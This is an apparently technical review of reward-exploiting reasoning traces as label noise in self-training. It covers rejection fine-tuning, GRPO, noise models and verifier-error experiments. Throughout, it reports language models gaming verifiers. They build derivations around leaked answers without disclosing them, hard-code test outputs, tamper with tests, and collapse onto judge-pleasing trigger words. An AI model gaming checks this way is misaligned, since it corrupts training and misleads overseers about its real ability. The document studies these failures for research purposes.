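# Reward-exploiting reasoning traces as label noise in self-training

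## Self-training on a model's own solutions, and where label noise enters

Self-training improves a machine-learning model by training it on its own outputs. A language model attempts a set of problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and an automatic check accepts some of the attempts. Developers then train the next version of the model on the accepted attempts. The method is cheap because nobody has to write worked solutions, and variants of it are now central to how developers teach language models to reason.

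Here, a trace is the full text a model writes when solving a problem, including its reasoning and final answer. The verifier is the automatic check that accepts or rejects each trace. It may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a test suite that runs the model's code, or another model acting as judge. Verifiers can reject good traces (false negatives) and accept bad ones (false positives). An exploit trace is one that the verifier accepts even though the model did not solve the task in the intended way, for example because the prompt leaked the answer, the model guessed, or it edited the tests. The contamination rate is the share of exploit traces among the traces kept for training.

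An exploit trace enters the training set just as an honest solution does, much like a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". The field of learning with noisy labels studies how to train on data with such errors. Some of its methods select the examples that are probably labeled correctly, while others estimate how often labels are wrong and correct for it. Both kinds of method rest on assumptions about what a label is and how it goes wrong, and exploit traces may not satisfy them.

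### One round of rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning is the simplest form of self-training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, break a round into three steps. The current model writes $n$ traces for each prompt. The verifier scores every trace, and the pipeline keeps those with the highest score, in practice the accepted ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

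$$\sum_{(x,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x),$$

where $D$ is the set of kept pairs, $x$ is a prompt, $a$ is a trace, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes that trace after that prompt. The updated model starts the next round. In their own runs each iteration took 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four traces for each.

Every kept trace has the same weight in that sum, regardless of how it passed the check. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so training raises the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. An answer matcher compares only the last line with a key, so the model learns to imitate hundreds or thousands of tokens when only a handful were checked.

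*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced an earlier form of this loop, called expert iteration, and tested it on the board game Hex. A slow tree search (the expert) finds good moves, a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models, replacing the search with a fixed answer key. Their model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, started from ten worked examples and trained on its own explanations when they ended in the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning.

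STaR drew one trace per question. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They discarded traces with a wrong answer or with arithmetic that failed when Python recalculated it, then removed near-duplicates by keeping one trace for each distinct list of equations. For LLaMA-7B, de-duplication cut the average number of correct traces per question from 53.3 to 5.25, and training on the remaining traces raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. De-duplication can also raise the contamination rate, because it reduces fifty copies of one valid derivation to a single example but keeps a lone flawed trace that has its own equations.

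Training on a model's reasoning when only the answer is checked requires an assumption about how the two are related. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, describe the working assumption of this line of research as being that if the final answer is correct, the reasoning that led to it is correct too. Zelikman and colleagues had assumed only that reasoning which ends in a right answer is better on average than reasoning which ends in a wrong one. That weaker assumption allows for many bad traces among those accepted, and they found some. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so random guessing succeeds about 20% of the time and simple word-similarity tricks about 30%. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) to collect more accepted traces, they got more right answers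 from wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, has the same ingredients but also learns from the traces it rejects. In its most common form, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of traces for one prompt, each trace gets a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and the training signal for trace $i$ is

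$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts one trace in a group of four. That trace scores about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each, so training makes the accepted trace more probable and the rest less. If all four pass or all four fail, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal. An exploit trace therefore does most harm on a hard prompt where it is the only one to pass, because training then raises its probability most strongly while lowering that of honest failed attempts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Discarding the rejected traces has a fairly small effect on accuracy. Over three mathematics benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues raised one 7-billion-parameter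 model from 23.6% to 52.3% with plain rejection fine-tuning, to 56.1% with a version that adds two stabilising devices from reinforcement learning, and to 56.3% with GRPO. The drawback appears late in training, when a model trained only on accepted traces has lost much of the variety in its outputs.

### Learning with noisy labels

In ordinary classification every example has a true label $y$, which is what it really is, and an observed label $\tilde y$, which is what the dataset records. The noise rate is the share of examples on which the two differ. A finer description is the transition matrix, a table with entries

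$$T_{ij}=p(\tilde y=j\mid y=i),$$

the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the recorded label $j$. If annotators often take wolves for huskies but seldom the reverse, the matrix holds that asymmetry and a single noise rate does not. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, also separate errors that depend only on the true class from errors that depend on the particular example, a distinction that turns out to matter a good deal for exploits.

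Research on learning from noisy labels exists because accurate labels cost more than inaccurate ones. Crowd workers and the text around images on web pages supply labels by the million, and Song and colleagues cite corruption levels of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. Even the test sets researchers use to compare models contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular datasets. Statisticians worked on the problem long before deep learning, but large neural networks made it pressing because they can fit an entire training set whatever proportion of its labels is wrong, and then perform badly on new data.

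Two families of remedies for label noise recur in this report. The first, small-loss selection, keeps the examples that the model already fits best, assuming their labels are correct. In one version, co-teaching, two networks choose examples for each other. The second family estimates the transition matrix and uses it to correct the training objective. Both require knowing which part of an example is the label. This is obvious in a dataset of animal photographs but not for reasoning traces, where the right choice depends on which family is used.

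### Two candidates for the label

In rejection fine-tuning, it is natural to treat the trace as the label of the prompt. The prompt $x$ corresponds to the photograph, the trace $a$ corresponds to the word "dog", and $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the loss of that label on that input. Small-loss selection and co-teaching need this reading because both rank examples by how badly the model fits their given labels. In *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), each network picks the small-loss examples from every batch for its partner to train on. The equivalent for traces is to rank the accepted ones by loss and drop those with the highest loss.

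The analogy is slightly imperfect. A photograph has one true label from a short list, while a mathematics problem has many correct traces, as the 5.25 distinct derivations per question in GSM8K show, and no list of them exists. "True label" must therefore mean the set of acceptable traces, and a noisy label is any kept trace outside that set. A transition matrix makes no sense under this definition, because it would need a row and a column for every text a model could write.

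The alternative is to treat the verifier's verdict as the label. Each example is then a pair of prompt and trace, the observed label is "accept" or "reject", and the true label is whether the trace deserved acceptance. The transition matrix is two by two, and its off-diagonal entries are the false-positive rate $\rho^+$, the probability that the verifier accepts a bad trace, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the probability that it rejects a good one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses this setup, estimates the two rates and adjusts the rewards accordingly.

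Kato and colleagues applied the verdict reading without using the vocabulary of noisy labels. They trained a classifier to output "true" or "false" for a problem, a trace and its answer, using 200 problems with known answers. They ran it over traces for 100,000 problems without answers and kept 2,911 of them. A small model fine-tuned on the result reached 30.1% on held-out problems, close to the 30.6% it reached with 3,000 labelled problems. They present the classifier as a judge of reasoning, but its training labels came from comparing the final answer with the key, so a lucky guess was labelled "true". The classifier learned to predict the observed label, and any ability to tell a guess from a derivation must come from something other than those labels.

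For rejection fine-tuning the verdict reading has an awkward consequence. The pipeline discards every rejected trace, so in the dataset it leaves behind the observed label is always "accept". A two-by-two matrix describes how two true classes spread over two observed classes, and here one of the observed classes is missing. Let $s$ be the share of all sampled traces that solve their problem as intended. By Bayes' rule the contamination rate among the kept traces is

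$$c=\frac{\rho^+(1-s)}{\rho^+(1-s)+(1-\rho^-)\,s}.$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of bad traces and never rejects a good one, the contamination rate $c$ is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, on problems that the model solves half the time. With the same verifier, $c$ is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, on problems that the model solves one time in ten. $c$ alone therefore does not determine how strict the verifier is, since a rate of 9% could come from a lax verifier on easy problems or a strict one on hard problems. Estimating the matrix requires the rejected traces, which RLVR has available during training, and some outside evidence about which traces were good.

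Errors can also occur in the answer key, which is set before the model writes anything. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, study this case in RLVR. They call a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer it lists, and inactive if the model never does. An active wrong key rewards the wrong answer. An inactive one makes every trace in the group fail, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Losing prompts this way is enough to hurt performance. With 800 training problems, raising the share of inactive wrong keys from 10% to 50% lowered one model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 44.5% to 36.1%. Yang and colleagues reject transition matrices for this setting because possible wrong answers form an open set without class boundaries. They also doubt small-loss selection, because small-loss samples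 in RLVR are not necessarily the useful ones. The objection to matrices is sound when answers or traces are the labels, but it does not apply when the verdict is the label, since verdicts have two classes by construction.

### Right answers by the wrong route, and wrong outputs that pass

Whether a trace counts as noise depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits, here called the true reward and the proxy reward. A correct guess has a clean label if the true reward is only for a correct final answer, but it is a false positive if the true reward also covers valid reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines a false positive as a correct final answer reached by a flawed path, and warns that self-improvement on such solutions may teach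 flawed deduction while appearing to make progress. This stricter definition is the right one for self-training, since the reasoning is most of what the model imitates.

Exploit traces then differ in whether the final output is correct. A correct answer may come from a leak. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, built a version of a mathematics dataset whose prompts contain the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In one of their examples, the model writes a plausible derivation that arrives at the leaked answer and never mentions the leak. When the number is removed, the model gets the problem wrong. A correct answer may also come from a guess, most easily where there are few options, or from memory. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*,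 made a trained 4-billion-parameter model give final answers without reasoning, and found the correct one among its 64 likeliest candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without a derivation, compared with 63% for problems with other flawed solutions. This is only suggestive evidence of recall, because 64 candidates is a generous allowance.

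A weak or tampered check can also let wrong outputs through. Test suites have gaps. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that still passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. A model with access to the test files or the scoring program can tamper with the check by changing them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out a four-level classification, which runs from padding an answer with features that tend to score well to altering the environment in which scoring happens. Tampering with tests or scoring programs belongs at the top level.

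| How the trace passed | Final output | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Correct | Removing the leak from the prompt |
| Guess or recalled answer | Correct | A check on the reasoning, or fresh problems with many possible answers |
| Gap in the check | Wrong | More tests, a stricter judge |
| Tampered check | Wrong or missing | Keeping the check out of the model's reach |

A better answer key repairs errors of the kind that Yang and colleagues study, where the key itself is wrong. It does not remove the leak or the guess, because in both cases the key was right and the answer matched it, so even a perfect key would accept the trace. The right-hand column therefore does not include a better key. Much of the engineering effort on verifiers goes into matching answers better, which does not address half of the cases in this table.

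The harm a leaked answer does depends on whether it stays in the training prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by RLVR on mathematics prompts that leaked the answer, and its final accuracy on the real task was 5.7%, against 48.4% for the same model trained on clean prompts. STaR leaked answers on purpose but removed them before training. When the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for an explanation that led to it, and kept the explanation for training with the hint deleted from the prompt. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. Part of that gain may come from covering more of the training problems, including harder ones. But deleting the hint also prevents the model from learning to look for it, and leaves only the explanation to imitate, which may be a good one.

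### Hard cases

A trace that guesses the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is an exploit trace because it did not solve the problem, even though the model has no intention to cheat and the prompt has no flaw. There will be many such traces. With five options and four traces per question, uniform guessing produces at least one accepted trace on $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, of the questions that the model cannot solve. A trace is harder to classify when it rules out three options by sound argument and guesses between the remaining two, because it is part solution and part luck, and a yes-or-no true label fits it badly.

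Whether hard-coding outputs is an exploit depends on the task. A program that only stores the expected results for the visible tests is an exploit if the task calls for computing them, but for a function that returns the number of days in a month, a competent programmer would write a stored table. Gupta and Joshi describe a close relative of this exploit on an inductive-logic benchmark, where models trained by RLVR listed the labels of the given examples instead of stating the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. A verifier cannot tell legitimate tables from exploits by their output alone, so the difference has to be in the specification or in hidden tests that the table does not cover.

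A solution can also reach the right answer despite one flawed step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and lists random guessing alongside arithmetic slips. Mang and colleagues sorted flawed solutions with correct answers into six kinds and counted 131 instances. In 15 of them the error had no effect on the answer, as when a solution finds $x=-5$ instead of $x=5$ and the question asks for $|x|$. In the largest group, with 34, the solution didn't check a precondition that happened to hold, such as $x$ not being zero before dividing by it. It seems wrong to call these errors exploits, because the model did the intended work carelessly and gained no extra reward from the carelessness. The 21 unexplained jumps to the right result are much closer to exploits.

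The choice of threshold therefore strongly affects the contamination rate, and published false-positive rates in mathematics do not directly give that rate. Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. To provoke this failure, they chose questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. The rates also include the careless steps.

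A filter that searches for suspicious language can discard honest solutions. Suppose a model notes in its trace that the tests cover only two inputs and that storing two results would pass, but then writes a correct general program. The model solved the task as intended, so the trace belongs in the training set, but the filter would remove it. The same filter would keep a derivation that uses a leaked answer without mentioning the leak. The definition therefore has to depend on how the trace was produced, which its wording may not reveal. Wang and colleagues test for this in the case of leaks by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one. They label the response genuine if the model still solves the problem and an exploit if it now fails. This test requires knowing where the leak is. For multiple-choice logic questions, where there is nothing to swap, they instead use a strong model's judgement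 of whether the reasoning supports the answer.

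## Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A verifier's error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors harm training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. When the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, the model became nearly as accurate as it did with a perfect verifier (82.2% against 85.6%). When the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they contained the word "python", the same model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems. The two verifiers differ in what their errors depend on, and learning theorists classify models of label noise by the same criterion.

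### Noise models from learning theory

In symmetric noise every label flips with the same probability $\eta$, whatever the example and whatever its true class:

$$P(\tilde y\neq y\mid x,y)=\eta<\tfrac12 .$$

A verifier that gave the wrong verdict on a random tenth of all traces, good and bad alike, would have $\eta=0.1$. This kind of noise is fairly harmless because it leaves the ranking of classifiers intact, as Diochnos (2026) shows in a survey, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. A classifier $h$ with true error rate $R(h)$ disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the label is correct and $h$ is wrong, or the label has flipped and $h$ is right. Adding the two probabilities gives

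$$\tilde R(h)=(1-\eta)R(h)+\eta\,(1-R(h))=\eta+(1-2\eta)R(h).$$

With 20% noise, classifiers whose true error rates are 5% and 15% disagree with the noisy labels 23% and 29% of the time. The better classifier still disagrees less often, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six, so detecting it takes more data. In the standard bound, the number of examples sufficient for learning grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. This is about 2.8 times the noise-free number at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%.

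Class-conditional noise has one flip rate for each true class. For verdicts these are the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$. The usual condition for learning is $\rho^++\rho^-<1$, so one rate may exceed one half if the other is small enough. In real verifiers the two rates usually differ. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

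In instance-dependent noise, the flip rate $\eta(x)$ depends on the example $x$. The best-known version, Massart noise, requires $\eta(x)\le\eta_b<\tfrac12$ for every $x$. Labels may be less reliable on hard examples, but each must still be more likely right than wrong. Verifiers tend to be worse on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A weak test suite violates Massart's condition, because a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time, and the probability of a wrong verdict on that program is therefore 1.

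Malicious noise is the worst case. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace each example, with probability $\beta$, by anything at all. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the internal state of the learner. They prove that no algorithm can then guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

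To get 90% accuracy, the share of corrupted examples must therefore stay below about 9%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) likewise reports that many efficient algorithms reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any fixed random noise rate below one half, whereas in several adversarial models the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

Diochnos's version of the proof uses only two possible examples, a common one that appears with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a rare one that appears with probability $\varepsilon$. Two candidate rules agree on the common example and disagree on the rare one. Whenever the adversary gets the chance, which happens with probability $\beta$, it supplies the rare example with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees the rare example correctly labelled with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and wrongly labelled with probability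 $\beta$. When $\beta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, these probabilities are equal, and the learner cannot tell which rule is true, however much data it sees. A small overall error rate is enough because all the errors fall on the rare example, which has few correct labels.

Kearns and Li also prove a result closer to rejection fine-tuning. Suppose the learner sees only positive examples, and a random share of them are really negative, with no adversary involved. For almost any class of rules, the tolerable share is again below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, while a learner that sees both positive and negative examples can often tolerate random errors at a rate close to one half. For some classes the limit is much lower, such as below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$ for conjunctions of conditions on $n$ variables. Rejection fine-tuning learns only from accepted traces, and its contamination rate corresponds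 to the share of false positives in this theorem. The bounds do not carry over, because the theorem concerns the worst case for a learner that must separate two classes, and a language model that imitates traces has a different task. But the theorem does suggest that a pipeline loses considerable protection against noise when it discards the rejected traces.

### When the model writes the examples

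These four models come from a setting where training does not affect the examples, as when an image classifier learns from a fixed set of photographs. In self-training, the model writes the traces, so every update changes which traces the verifier judges next.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random from systematic verifier errors. An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the trace is good or bad, and not on anything else about the prompt or the trace. The false positive and false negative rates then stay constant throughout training. A systematic error is a function of the prompt and the trace, as when a verifier accepts any number within 10% of the correct one. Its rates can rise or fall as the model learns to produce or avoid whatever triggers the error. In the older terminology of label-noise research, this is instance-dependent noise in which the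 learner helps determine the instances.

Gupta and Joshi define an exploitable false positive as a systematic one whose trigger the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Some language-model judges, for example, approve a response that consists only of a colon, which any model can learn to write. One audited mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. This error is also systematic, but there is little to exploit, because a model that can reliably miss the right answer by exactly one has more or less solved the problem.

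Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues gave the "python" verifier to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, the model never wrote the word, and training went as it would have with a perfect verifier. An exploit trace can also come from an error that is not exploitable. A model that learns to guess on multiple-choice questions cannot learn to guess better than chance, so with five options its lucky guesses behave much like random false positives at a rate of 20%.

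### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Write $r^*$ for the true reward (1 for a good trace, 0 for a bad one) and $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward. On average a bad trace earns $\rho^+$ and a good one $1-\rho^-$, or in one line:

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*=\rho^++J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

$J$, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the difference in expected reward between a good trace and a bad one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. A negative $J$ means the verifier is more likely to accept a bad trace than a good one.

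GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each trace's reward. If a share $s$ of the traces for a prompt are good, the mean is $\rho^++Js$ on average. Subtracting it cancels $\rho^+$ and leaves an average of $J(1-s)$ for a good trace and $-Js$ for a bad one, which is the signal from a perfect verifier multiplied by $J$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the average gap between good and bad traces is $J/\sigma$. For a verifier with $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.1$ on a prompt that the model solves half the time, the gap is $0.7/0.497$, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. Methods that correct rewards for known error rates use the same factor $J$.

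Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a law of motion for training. In their simplest model, where each trace for a prompt is either good or bad, the good share changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right is positive except possibly $J$, so the sign of $J$ alone sets the direction. If it is positive, good traces take over in the end however noisy the verifier is, and the noise only affects how long that takes. If it is zero nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative the bad traces take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with artificial noise in the rewards, and validation accuracy changed direction at about $J=0$, as predicted.

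The factor $s^2$ in the equation also makes progress very slow on hard prompts, where good traces are rare. If the model never produces a good trace, $s$ stays at zero, even with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves $J$ at only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise.

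The prediction that noise affects only the speed of training is too optimistic in practice, because training runs end. At $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' models finished at 16.0% when false negatives made up most of the noise and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. The difference between 16.0% and 14.6% is small, but larger than we would expect if only $J$ determined the outcome. Many pipelines also penalize drift from the starting model. Training then settles at a mixture of good and bad traces that depends on $J$, and running it for longer may not close the gap with clean rewards.

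The derivation assumes that every bad trace has the same chance of acceptance, and this assumption matters more than either of these limits. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift as the model changes, and that their equation then gives only the direction at each moment. When errors are exploitable, this drift is the most important effect.

### Injected errors on an arithmetic task

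Egashira and colleagues chose a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly, so they could track it separately from the training reward. The model adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 256 traces per step in groups of four. They gave the verifier either random errors or a simple rule that produced systematic ones.

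The table gives the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
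| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Random errors behaved roughly as the theory predicts, although OLMo3-7B with 50% false negatives was still 13.5 points short when training stopped. Systematic false negatives did little damage either, because the model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so the false-negative rate started near 1. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at the task. The OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

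False positives with a learnable trigger were much worse. With the verifier that accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every trace earned the full reward, so the groups contained no contrast between better and worse traces, and learning stalled. The model missed further improvement but kept the ability it had, since a nearly correct sum is a step toward a correct one.

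The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began its reply with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program, followed by a made-up output containing an arbitrary number.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

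$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the score that output $y$ would get relative to its group from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They computed it for three-word phrases in 9,216 outputs from the untrained model, then ran 51 separate trainings, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

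| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A common phrase that goes with bad answers led to collapse. In the last row, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering. A rarer phrase with nearly the same conditional advantage died out and did no harm. Phrases that go with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or not.

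Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product is most negative for "reason step by", the case that collapsed, but it does not rank the other outcomes correctly, because "let me verify" has a negative product and the best result of the four. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat advantage and frequency as separate factors, which fits these cases better.

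None of this shows up in $J$. The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so $\rho^-$ was zero and $J=1-\rho^+$ could never fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, the model should then have learned or stayed the same, but its accuracy fell from about 20% to below 1%. This is probably because the theory treats each prompt separately. On prompts where the model has no correct answer, all the reward goes to the "python" style, and that habit can spread to prompts the model used to solve.

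The overall false-positive rate was misleading in another test as well. Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers only on one side of the correct value, which halved the accepted interval. The stricter verifier produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The plateaus and collapses recurred over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the experiments used one arithmetic task and hand-made triggers, most of which worked every time. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. Using a perfect verifier every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine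 it with correct work.

### Whether "adversarial" is the right word

Nobody in these experiments wants the model to fail, yet the errors concentrate where they earn the most reward. Diochnos separates noise from poisoning by who picks the examples. Under noise, chance decides which examples can be corrupted, and an adversary at most decides what to do with them. A poisoning adversary chooses the examples, within a budget. Exploits look more like poisoning, since training steadily raises the probability of whatever passes, but no budget limits them. Even the malicious noise of Kearns and Li has a fixed rate $\beta$, while the false-positive rate in the arithmetic task rose to nearly 1 within fifty steps.

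In some respects, exploits are milder than malicious noise. Kearns and Li's adversary picks the errors that most mislead the learner. Training selects only for acceptance, and an accepted exploit may be harmless, like a "Certainly" in front of a correct sum. Training can also reinforce only what the model already writes occasionally. The errors are therefore adversarial in the sense that they depend on the state of the learner and concentrate where they earn reward, but the term is misleading if it suggests that they are as damaging as they could be, or that a guarantee against a fixed share of malicious examples would cover them.

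### Leaky tests that did little harm

The triggers in the arithmetic task were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the false positives of a test suite that developers use and found almost no damage. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added roughly a hundred tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests let through. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward and keeping everything else the same. Each version was trained for 400 steps with each of five seeds. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the margin for a meaningful difference in advance.

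Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests. When both models were scored with the extra tests on 292 exercises outside the training set, the model trained on leaky tests was only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin of 1.5.

Some of the extra tests are themselves faulty, so part of the leaked reward went to correct code. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong. Training therefore reinforced more than a thousand wrong programs. They had little effect, probably because they had nothing in common that the model could learn. On the exercise that leaked the most reward, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and the share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps. That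 share did not grow in an extension to 800 steps with two other small models, although for one of them a rise of about four percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

GRPO also limits the harm, because a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass. Wrong programs earned all the reward in only 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed.

These errors are still not random, because a given wrong program passes every time, so repeated attempts do not average the error out as they would a random flip. Zhang's result is evidence that a systematic, persistent error can do little damage if it has no trigger that works across problems. It is weaker evidence that leaky tests are safe in general. Both versions of the model improved by only about two or three points on new exercises, so there was little gain for the leak to reduce, and a gap of 0.75 points would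 have been a sizeable part of it. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also learn shortcuts that these models did not.

### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's synthesis sorts such results by whether the model can trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger either stay bounded, as in Zhang's case, or gradually reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang observed a gradual decline when they replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

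Sorting errors this way explains why some papers appear to contradict each other. Those that conclude an imperfect verifier is good enough flipped rewards at random, while those that conclude noisy data is destructive used wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

Exploitable errors also occur in verifiers that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. The other five did not, which suggests that collapse depends heavily on whether a model happens to find the trigger. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, models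 found six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

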